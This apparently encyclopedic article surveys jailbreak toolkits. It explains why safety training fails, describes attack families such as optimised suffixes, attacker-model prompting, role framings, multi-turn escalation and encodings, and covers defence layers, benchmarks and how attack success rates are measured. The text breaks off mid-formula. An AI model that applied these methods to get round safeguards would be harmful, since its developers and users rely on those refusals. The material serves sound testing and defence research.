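# Jailbreak Toolkits for Testing and Building AI Defences

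## Jailbreaks, defences and the need for shared tools

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The term mostly applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud and malicious software. A jailbreak toolkit is a software library that offers many jailbreak methods through a common interface, runs them against a model and scores the results. Researchers use toolkits to find weaknesses in models, measure how well defences work and supply attacks for training new defences.

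NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's main user. In a related attack, indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later processes, and the victim is often the user.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), expresses a jailbreak as a short formula. An attacker takes a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse and applies a transformation T to produce a jailbreak prompt, P′ = T(P). The model returns a response R = M(P′). The attack succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true, where the judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge compares the response with P rather than P′ because the transformed wording may make the intent hard to recognise.

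### Why a model trained to refuse can still comply

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text from a very large and varied collection of writing, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why the refusals fail.

One proposed explanation for why jailbreaks work is competing objectives. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other so that the first two heavily penalise a refusal. Another is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more ground than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it was never trained to refuse.

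Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing attacks from it and running them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety testing, which earlier safety work had specifically addressed, and 317 others that they did not look at until they had collected their data. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers' testing. As a control, the researchers reversed the instructions in an attack built on competing objectives, and GPT-4 produced no restricted output on any prompt in the set. This suggests that the attack worked because of the conflict between aims, and not merely because of the prompt's odd form.

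From this they argued that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training, and that larger models would not fix the problem. The evidence since then is mixed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that this recent Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with as many as 99.4% under a single reusable attack. A model's refusal rate on plain requests is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks. Some developers have done much better. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran a large set of fixed attacks and found none that worked across most requests in a risk area for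 Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found dozens that did for Grok 4.5. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that many leading models now resist most of the well-known techniques, but that people keep finding new ones.

### Red teaming and the attacker's access

AI developers call the search for such weaknesses red teaming, a term borrowed from cybersecurity. A red team looks for vulnerabilities in a system, or ways to misuse it, so that its owner can fix them. Much of this work still depends on people. Bengio and colleagues describe one public effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

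*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues for automated testing because human testers are slow and cannot cover every situation a model will meet. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the usual automated setup, in which an attack model generates inputs, a target model responds, and a judge model assesses the responses. The review adds that older models with weaker safeguards often make better attackers, because a well-defended model may refuse to write the attack, while judging usually calls for a newer and more capable model.

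An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and internal values, as anyone can when a developer publishes the weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, through a chat window or a programming interface. NIST also recognises grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge of the model.

Black-box attackers can have different levels of access. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker a chat interface but no control over earlier messages or the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. Some interfaces reveal more, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, which an automated search can exploit. NIST points out that attacks developed on an open-weight model can transfer to closed models, so keeping a model's weights secret does not rule out white-box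 methods.

### Families of attack

Surveys classify the attacks differently. Xu and colleagues list seven types and NIST lists three broad categories, but many attacks would fit under more than one heading. Five families cover most of what a toolkit contains.

Some jailbreaks use optimised text, which a search algorithm produces by repeatedly altering a prompt and keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. The best-known example, GCG, needs white-box access because it uses the target's gradients (internal values that show how a change in the input would shift the output). In other attacks, another model writes the prompts. In methods such as PAIR, the attacking model receives the target's replies and uses them to revise its prompt.

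Human-designed framings present the request through a role, a story or an appeal to authority that makes compliance look legitimate. Multi-turn attacks, of which Crescendo is the standard example, spread the request over a conversation that begins harmlessly and escalates. Encodings and rare languages exploit mismatched generalisation by putting the request into a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training barely covered.

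Most of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues list need only black-box access, so anyone with an account can try them.

### Where defences act

Defences can act at five points, from the model's training to just before a user receives its answer. The table gives the main drawback of each.

| Point of action | What the defence does | Main drawback | Source for the drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes the model's own weights so that it refuses more reliably | Every model needs its own training run, data and expertise | Xu and colleagues |
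| Input screening | Blocks suspicious requests, using rules or a guard model (a separate classifier) | Attackers can fool the classifier, which may also fail on the same inputs as the model it protects | NIST |
| Input modification | Rewords or slightly scrambles the request, or adds safety instructions to it | Rewording costs computation and can make answers worse | NIST |
| Generation | Steers or interrupts the choice of words while the model is producing its response | Extra computation can slow down every response | Xu and colleagues |
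| Output screening | Blocks or rewrites a harmful response before the user receives it | A jailbroken model can encode its response so that the filter misses it | Mazeika and colleagues |

The boundaries are less firm than a table makes them look. For example, Xu and colleagues treat system-prompt safety instructions as a separate class, while *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) groups them with the detection and alteration of prompts. The second grouping is practical because all of these measures work from outside the model, so a company can use them without access to the model's weights and update them as attacks change. Retraining the model or monitoring its internal values during generation requires white-box access.

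Each layer has known weaknesses, so developers often stack several, a practice known as defence in depth. For example, they might combine a safety-trained model with filters on its inputs and outputs. This complicates testing, because an attack that beats the model alone may fail against the whole system, and a result for one configuration does not carry over to another. Xu and colleagues also found that research has produced fewer and less varied defence methods than attack methods, which they attribute partly to attackers needing to find only one way through.

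### Three kinds of toolkit

Dozens of attacks, five places to put a defence and several levels of access produce more combinations than a single research group can implement from scratch. Three kinds of shared toolkit exist to save researchers that work.

Benchmarks standardise the harmful requests and the scoring so that results from different groups are comparable. HarmBench, for example, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 involving only text and 110 that also involve images. JailbreakBench, another widely used benchmark, also standardises the system prompts and conversation templates. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. It also measures whether models answer harmless requests; without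 this measurement, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

Research frameworks supply interchangeable parts. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyJailbreak as building attacks from modules, such as selection, transformation, constraints and evaluation, which a researcher can recombine. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) offers 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 evaluation methods, which the user selects by editing a configuration file. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), all attacks share one programming interface and all defences share another, so a new attack can run against the existing defences without special adaptation.

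Scanners are for practitioners. NIST lists two open-source scanners, garak and PyRIT, separately from the benchmarks, as tools to help developers find vulnerabilities in their models. A developer who runs one mainly wants a list of vulnerabilities to fix, and may not care whether the score matches a published figure.

Some projects straddle these lines. HarmBench includes working implementations of the attacks it compares, and TeleAI-Safety has its own set of 342 test samples.

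### The incompatible tests that came before

Researchers pushed for common tools because they couldn't tell from published results which attack was strongest. By early 2024 many groups had published automated attacks, each with its own success figures. Mazeika and colleagues examined ten of these papers and found at least nine distinct evaluation setups. PAIR and TAP, two closely related methods, used the same setup, and AutoDAN used GCG's setup alongside another. The papers shared no other setups, and three of the ten evaluated only one method.

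Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the length of the response that a tester lets the target generate could shift the attack success rate (the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful) by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not standardised this length, so a gap of that size between two attacks could come entirely from a setting in the test software. Several papers had also scored their attacks on the same measure that the attacks were built to optimise, which can inflate the results.

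HarmBench tested 18 attack methods on 33 models using the same procedure. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models. This would have been hard to establish from separate papers that each used different tests. It also means that a defence's result against one or two attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against others.

Common benchmarks have not fully standardised evaluation, which Xu and colleagues still describe as fragmented two years later. Wu and colleagues note that adding a published attack to a framework takes considerable manual effort, because someone must first work out from the paper how the attack operates, when it applies and the order of its steps.

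### One library, two uses

Mazeika and colleagues wanted HarmBench to support the "codevelopment" of attacks and defences as well as comparison. To demonstrate this, they trained a model to refuse attacks that a search algorithm kept updating during the training. This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers need specific examples of failure to train against, and adversaries keep looking for new ones. Adversarial training therefore needs a steady supply of new attacks, which a toolkit that generates them in bulk can provide.

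The same attacks can thus be used to test a model and to train it, but the two uses interfere with each other. A model that refuses an attack after training on it may have learned something general about harmful requests, or it may only have learned to recognise that attack, and its score would look the same either way. HarmBench partly addresses this by reserving 410 of its 510 behaviours for testing and forbidding anyone to tune an attack or a defence on them. But that rule covers harmful requests and not attack methods, so a defence can still be tested against the same method it was trained on.

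## How a toolkit runs an attack and reproduces published ones

HarmBench runs every attack in three steps. It turns a harmful request, such as one for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types), into test prompts. It then collects the target model's completions and classifies each one as a success or a failure. Each step involves choices that can change the final score, so reproducing a published result requires copying those choices as well as the attack.

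### One request in three steps

First, an attack method turns the request into test cases, the prompts that the target model will receive. The simplest method, used as a baseline, sends the request unchanged. Another baseline inserts it into jailbreak templates that people have shared online. Other methods, such as PAIR and GCG, refine the prompt over many tries, which can take a lot of computing power. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG took 20 minutes to produce a single test case for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

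Next, the target model answers each test case. HarmBench lets it generate 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This prevents one attack from beating another by chance. Greedy decoding is less realistic, though, because chatbots usually pick at random among the likely tokens, and a user who asks again may get a different answer.

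Finally, a classifier compares each completion with the original request. The completion counts as a success if the model wrote the keylogger or clearly tried to. Code with bugs counts, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure whether the model's safeguards held, not how well it programs. Code that comes with a warning also counts, but a reply that only discusses keyloggers does not. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a complete answer to the original question, so a half-finished keylogger could pass HarmBench's test and fail JailMeter's.

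HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge from earlier work. They wanted an open model because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, and everyone's scores could then shift even if the attacks and targets stayed the same. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, HarmBench compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of the completion and the original, so the benchmark does not have to distribute the copyrighted text.

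### How HarmBench chose its 510 requests

To decide what to include, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They then used the summary to write, by hand, requests for things that would break a law or a widely held norm. Of the 510 behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background passage and 110 come with an image. They cover seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment.

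The researchers then went through the list several times to remove or reword "dual-intent behaviours", which are requests that many people make for innocent reasons. For example, ransomware uses encryption code, but so does ordinary security software, and developers are unlikely to want a model to refuse to write it. If a benchmark included that request, it would count every helpful answer as a jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues found this problem throughout earlier test sets. Their filtering makes a successful attack easier to interpret, but it also removes the ambiguous requests on which developers probably find it hardest to set a policy, so HarmBench scores give little evidence of how a model handles them.

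HarmBench also examined whether an answer would give a criminal anything that a search engine would not. One researcher searched Google for answers to 20 random behaviours from each of three test sets. The searches succeeded for 55% of the behaviours from MaliciousInstruct and 50% of those from AdvBench, two earlier sets, but for none of the HarmBench behaviours that come with background material. The percentages are rough because one person searched for only 60 behaviours, but the difference is large.

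Those hard-to-search requests also got past the models more often. Without any attack, they succeeded 46% of the time on average, compared with 24% for the self-contained ones. A benchmark of only short, self-contained requests would have made the same models look safer.

### Interchangeable parts

HarmBench mainly standardises the requests and the scoring. A researcher who also wants to swap the defence or the judge needs parts that exchange data in an agreed format. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a library built this way, with separate modules for attacks, defences and evaluation, and supporting modules that load models and datasets, manage settings and keep logs. The target can be a model on the researcher's own machine or one a company offers over the internet.

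AISafetyLab has 16 defences. Three of them change the model itself through further training. The other 13 work while the model is in use, and take one of three forms depending on when they act:

- Before generation, a defence receives the user's message and returns a possibly altered version, with a flag that shows whether to reject it.
- During generation, it receives the model and the conversation and returns a response.
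- After generation, it receives the response and returns a safer one.

Every judge takes a request and a response and returns a verdict. A user can therefore stack several defences, or replace one judge with another, by changing a few lines of code.

The attack module has four kinds of building block, which match stages that many published attacks share. One loads the models and data, another alters candidate prompts, another selects the most promising ones, and the last supplies a signal that guides the next round of changes. A researcher can make a new attack by replacing one block.

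To demonstrate the library, Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safeguards, first undefended and then with each of the 16 defences. They used the same 50 HarmBench requests and the same judge for all 221 combinations. Running these with 29 separate pieces of research code would have taken a lot of work.

Some differences between models remain even with a common interface. GCG works on individual tokens, and models split text into tokens differently, so Zhang and colleagues had to write special handling for particular models.

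### An archive of prompts

Attack code can generate prompts for a new target, but rerunning it may not reproduce the prompts behind the published result. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) archives the prompts themselves. Many earlier papers had withheld theirs, and websites where people collected jailbreaks had gone offline. Each record contains the harmful goal, the prompt, the model's response and the judge's verdict, along with the attack's settings and the number of queries it made. Other researchers can replay the same prompts against a new model or defence.

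JailbreakBench standardises the requests, the judge and how defences run, but not the attack code. Chao and colleagues expected a good attacker to tailor the attack to each defence, which a fixed implementation would discourage. Replaying old prompts omits this tailoring, so it gives only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours, 55 of them new and the rest from earlier sets. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for help running a charity fraud is a question about past charity frauds. The counterparts help catch defences that work by refusing almost everything.

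Anyone can submit an attack by uploading its prompts and settings. Chao and colleagues ask for results on Vicuna and Llama 2 so that attacks can be compared, but set no limits on an attack's parameters. Submitters may not use the benchmark's own judge when they develop an attack or a defence, because they could exploit its mistakes. The maintainers can check entries by hand and flag those with many false successes. They accept new defences and publicly available models too, but flag any that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests.

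HarmBench and JailbreakBench are both meant to make results comparable, but their results for the same attack can differ greatly. GCG succeeded on 34.5% of HarmBench's self-contained requests against Llama 2 7B, but on only 3% of JailbreakBench's. The JailbreakBench paper attributes its lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. The benchmarks also cut off responses at different lengths, 512 tokens in HarmBench and 150 by default in JailbreakBench. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark was used.

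An open archive also has risks. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,803 jailbreak responses in JailbreakBench's archive, with no ethical warning in the repository. Chao and colleagues had argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information and that developers could train safer models on the prompts. Their argument is stronger for the prompts than for the responses, because replaying an attack requires the prompt, while the response is mainly useful for checking the judge.

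### Code that no longer runs

Publishing code does not guarantee that others can use it. Chu and colleagues tried to run the software behind 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, all published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers worked on each repository independently, with a limit of four hours. The code ran without changes for only 39% of the benchmarks, and for a third of the 12 jailbreak benchmarks. It usually failed because of mismatched software versions or file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine. Chu and colleagues saw no significant improvement over the two years.

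Most users can fix such faults, but two groups that fix the same benchmark in different ways may publish results under its name that are not comparable. For instance, older benchmarks that did not specify a version of OpenAI's programming library could stop working when OpenAI released a new one.

Of the 382 non-benchmark papers that Chu and colleagues collected on the same topics, only 44% had an accessible code repository. Anyone who wants to add an attack from one of the rest to a library has to rebuild it from the paper's description.

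### Turning papers into attack modules

Adding newly published attacks by hand can take weeks or months, so a benchmark starts to go out of date as soon as it is released. *Jailbreak Foundry* automates the work with three AI agents: a planner, a coder and an auditor.

The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification. It lists the attack's steps in order, the prompt templates word for word, and the parameters with their default values. If the researchers published code, the planner uses it to settle points the paper leaves open. The coder turns the specification into a module that fits the library's common interface, then tests and corrects it until it runs.

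The auditor then checks the module against the specification line by line, without running it. A small change to a template or a retry rule can alter how often an attack works, and a quick trial run might not reveal the difference. The auditor therefore accepts the module only if it has no missing steps, wrong parameters or undocumented changes in behaviour, and otherwise sends the coder a list of faults. If the module still hasn't passed after a fixed number of rounds, the system goes ahead with the version it has.

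In the last stage, the system tests the module using the same requests, target model and attack settings as the paper and, where feasible, the same judge. If the new success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and tries to repair the module.

*Jailbreak Foundry* reports results for 30 attacks. Building a module took 28.2 minutes on average, ranging from 3 to 96 minutes, and the coder's tests took up much of that time. The average excludes the final test on the paper's full set of requests. Shared code saves much of the effort because, on average, only 17.5% of the code behind a module is specific to its attack.

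The choice of model matters most for the planner, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro in the main experiment. When the researchers substituted Kimi K2.5, the success rate of one complex attack, GTA, fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planner it was 94%, so a poor specification was worse than none. The effect was smaller for a second attack, and a third improved slightly, so the planner seems to matter most for complicated methods.

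### How close the copies came

On average, the reproduced success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average hides larger errors in individual attacks, because positive and negative errors cancel. For example, ISA came out 16 points below its published rate and SATA-MLM 20 points above, yet their average error is only 2 points.

The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each error, was 5.7 points. It is a better guide to how far off a typical copy was. Six of the 30 copies missed by more than ten points. The table shows the largest misses in each direction and two close matches.

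| Attack | Original code available? | Published success rate | Reproduced success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Yes | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | Yes | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | Yes | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| DeepInception | Yes | 41.6% | 42.0% | +0.4 |
| WordGame | No | 96.4% | 95.7% | −0.7 |
| SCP | No | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | Yes | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

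On average, the copies scored only 0.26 points above the originals, so they had little overall tendency to be too strong or too weak. But the repair stage helped produce that balance. It starts only when a module scores too low, and it keeps the repaired version only if it scores at least as high as before. The system has no matching step for modules that score too high. For the six attacks that went through repair, the average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. That would raise the average for all 30 by about 1.7 points, so without repairs the copies would have been slightly weaker than the originals.

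A reproduction is also imperfect if it scores higher than the original attack. The SATA-MLM module had stronger retries and produced fewer invalid prompts than the original. A defender may prefer the stronger attack as a test, but its score doesn't measure how well the published method works.

Two programs can have the same success rate but work differently, and matching rates are especially weak evidence when both are near 100%. *Jailbreak Foundry* therefore checked some modules directly. It ran the original and reproduced versions of Past-Tense, an attack that keeps rewording a request until it succeeds, on three requests and got the same outcomes. It also compared four other modules with the original code by hand and scored them between 12 and 16 out of 16 for fidelity. One of them, ReNeLLM, scored 13 even though its success rate was 13.5 points too high. The checks suggest that the modules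 preserve the core of each attack, but they cover only five of the 30 modules.

### Missing code and missing settings

The researchers had usable original code for 22 of the attacks and built the other eight from the papers alone. When the published gaps are averaged by group, the attacks with code score about 2 points above their original rates, and those without it score about 4.5 points below. The overall average is close to zero partly because these errors offset each other.

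A direct test on five attacks produced a larger difference. Modules built from the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time, and modules built with the original code succeeded 86.3% of the time. The papers had reported an average of 77.0%, about ten points from either result. Access to the code made the attacks stronger but barely brought the average closer to the published figure. The choice of attacks may explain part of this, because the five included some whose reproductions most exceeded the published results.

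The loss depended on how much supporting code the attack needed. Without their repositories, EquaCode, which is little more than a template, lost about 5 points, while GTA, which plays out a scenario over several turns, lost almost 49. The papers usually explained the main idea but left out details such as default values, retry rules and the exact format the prompt requires. The copy of ISA matched the logic of the available code, but its rate was 16 points too low. *Jailbreak Foundry* suggests that the remaining causes were settings such as message formatting and the limit on response length.

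HarmBench had to make similar compromises by hand. It left out the MasterKey attack because the full code was not public. It used a simpler version of PAP, which rewrites requests to be more persuasive, because PAP's specially trained rewriting model was unavailable. To save money, it also replaced the closed models inside several attacks with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and acknowledged that this could make the attacks less effective. A low HarmBench score for a modified attack may therefore underestimate the original.

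Sometimes the original conditions no longer exist. Mazeika and colleagues left out the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models because the company had not guaranteed access to them beyond June 2024. The original papers for three of the attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* used human judges, but the reproduction used GPT-4o, so some of the gap in results for those three may come from the change of judge rather than the module.

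A missing setting can also change which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of DeepInception and an attack based on rewriting. If a paper does not state how many attempts it allowed, a later researcher could copy the attacks exactly and still reach the opposite conclusion about which is stronger.

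Many attacks also have their own parameters, such as the number of conversation rounds or examples. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that papers often report only a few of the possible combinations and compare a new attack with a single configuration of each older one. *Jailbreak Foundry* likewise checks one representative setting per paper. A close match shows that the module works at that setting, but it could still differ from the original attack at others.

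### How attacks go stale

An accurate copy of an attack becomes less useful as a test once developers have trained their models to resist it. Chao and colleagues saw signs of this with the most popular template from the website Jailbreak Chat. The template succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against it because it was so well known.

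HarmBench's results for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June and November 2023, give clearer evidence. The success rate of templates shared online fell from 24.5% to 2.8%, while the rate for plain requests with no attack rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. Training on the known templates would explain this pattern, but a general improvement in safety would not. A toolkit that contained only those templates would have shown a large improvement, even though the model had become easier to misuse with plain requests.

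Success rates also vary widely between attacks on later models. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran its 30 attacks on GPT-5.1, and six never succeeded, including TAP, a 2023 method that had succeeded 86% of the time in the paper's reproduction on GPT-4o. But a version of JAIL-CON, from October 2025, succeeded on 94% of requests. An attack's age did not reliably predict its success, since AIR, from October 2024, still reached 78%, while Alphabet Index Mapping, from June 2025, scored zero.

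An old attack can also become effective again. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges found the response harmful. A family of static attacks almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The researchers ran PAP as a single attempt with no feedback from the target, and it succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 but 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. PAP and TAP together succeeded in 8.19% of attempts on Fable 5.1, the highest rate of the three models. A maintainer who had dropped PAP after the Fable 5 result would have missed the increase, so it makes sense to keep old attacks in a library even after they stop working.

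Toolkits need to add new attacks as well as keep old ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* has a public leaderboard where researchers can submit an attack, check it against the conditions in their paper and then run it under the same conditions as the other attacks. So far its experiments cover only text-based attacks that do not need a model's internal values, and an attack that does not fit the common interface still needs manual work. The automation also creates a security risk, because a submitted paper or repository could contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read it.

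## What an attack success rate measures

The main number that a toolkit reports is the attack success rate, or ASR. Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, define it over a set D of harmful requests:

ASR = (requests in D for which the judge marks the attack's result as a success) ÷ (all requests in D)

Mazeika and colleagues define HarmBench's rate over test cases instead. For one harmful behaviour y, an attack produces N test cases, x₁ to x_N. The target model f answers each of them, and a classifier c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

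ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

The two formulas give the same result when the attack makes one attempt per request. When it makes more, the first formula can count a request as a success if at least one attempt works, while the second averages over all the attempts. Papers call both numbers the attack success rate, though the two can differ greatly.

### Three versions of the rate

The simplest attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Another version counts a request as a success if any of N attempts at it works. Making more attempts per request tends to raise the second rate but not the first.

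Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the request. The average rate is 2%. If the attacker tries each request 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the any-of-50 rate is about 64%. Now suppose instead that 2 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do. The average is again 2%, but extra attempts don't help, so the any-of-50 rate stays at 2%.

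A developer can't predict from an average success rate alone how well a model will resist someone who keeps trying. To measure that, a tester has to sample many responses to each request and record the success rate for each one. The any-of-N rate applies to an attacker who can retry freely and recognise a good answer. The average better describes the risk from someone who gets one try, perhaps because the provider bans suspicious accounts quickly.

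The third version counts a request as a success if any of several variants of the attack works on it. The variants may use different templates, suffixes or model settings. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the requests, each has a success rate of only 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten succeeds on every request.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that "Top-1" means the success rate of the best single template in the paper on GPTFuzzer, an automated attack, but success by any variant in JailbreakRadar, a comparison of 17 attack methods on eight models. They also distinguish rates by whether the attacker chose the best template using the same requests that were used to calculate the final score. Reusing the requests inflates the score, because the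 best template's lead on them may be partly luck.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research treat the success rate from a red team's few hundred attacks as an estimate of how the model would fare against many others. Similarly, a drug trial records survival among its participants to estimate what will happen to future patients.

What the rate estimates depends on a threat model, which in their framework has three parts:

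- the success criterion, an exact definition of an undesirable response
- the distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests that attackers would make and how often
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access and query budget.

A toolkit can only approximate the success criterion and the goals. It uses a judge for the criterion and a list of requests for the goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately estimate its own quantity. A biased judge or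 a poor choice of requests can make a rate inaccurate, and confidence intervals won't reveal the problem because they cover only the chance variation in a sample.

### Extra attempts that look like a better attack

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings the model uses to pick its words. The original paper reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But GCG got only one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of those 392 for the judge. Over 392 independent attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. Chouldechova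 and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would credit GCG with a success if any of 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces along the way worked.

To find out how much the settings contributed, they repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests and took 49 responses to each request at every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the average rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words.) But the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

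The cause is the same as in the 2% example. As the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 attempts, the requests that gained a small chance became much more likely to succeed at least once. The results for Llama 2 7B were less clear-cut because its average rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings do matter for some models.

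JailbreakRadar's comparison has a similar flaw. It allowed each attack about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of its 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one response that was judged a success. The best of JailbreakRadar's 17 attacks had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, the result suggests that many elaborate attacks did no better than asking the same question repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who reports an any-of-N rate for a new attack to show that the attack beats repeated plain requests.

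### Requests that are not really harmful

The same 160 requests also illustrate a failure of validity. JailbreakRadar reported that plain requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 80% of the time in some categories. These rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe, because many of the requests were innocuous. One in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps.

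JailbreakRadar reported a success rate above 80% for requests about political activities and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering one request would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, without giving it the details it would need to do it. HarmBench reduces this problem by filtering out dual-intent requests.

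Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. A model may fail more often on fraud than on hate speech only because the fraud requests were easier.

### How judges decide

Even with sound requests and equal budgets, the rate depends on the judge. Ran and colleagues reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found four ways to judge whether an attack succeeded: human labelling, keyword rules, text classifiers and general chat models with written instructions. Human labels are the usual reference point but are slow and expensive to produce. One team in the review paid its annotators $27.50 an hour.

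Keyword rules count a response as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They take almost no compute to run and were the second most common method in the review. But they count a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases as a jailbreak, and a harmful answer with an apology at the start or a warning at the end as a refusal.

HarmBench found that response length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% when keyword judges were used. The rate fell as responses got longer, probably because a longer response has more room for a phrase on the list. HarmBench therefore fixed the response length and used a trained classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues think the length effect is more a sign of a bad judge than a reason to standardise length. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so an accurate judge should not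 change its verdict.

A classifier's quality depends on the labelled examples it is trained on. Commercial moderation services are poorly suited to judging jailbreaks because they look for offensive or dangerous language and do not check whether the response answers the request, so they can miss calmly worded instructions for a crime. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran three preliminary tests on candidate judges, using responses that refuse at first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful responses to a different request. Many of the judges used in earlier papers did badly on these tests.

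A general chat model needs no training, only instructions, but these differ from paper to paper. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to make this approach more exact with a rubric. The judge model decides whether the response refuses, and then rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

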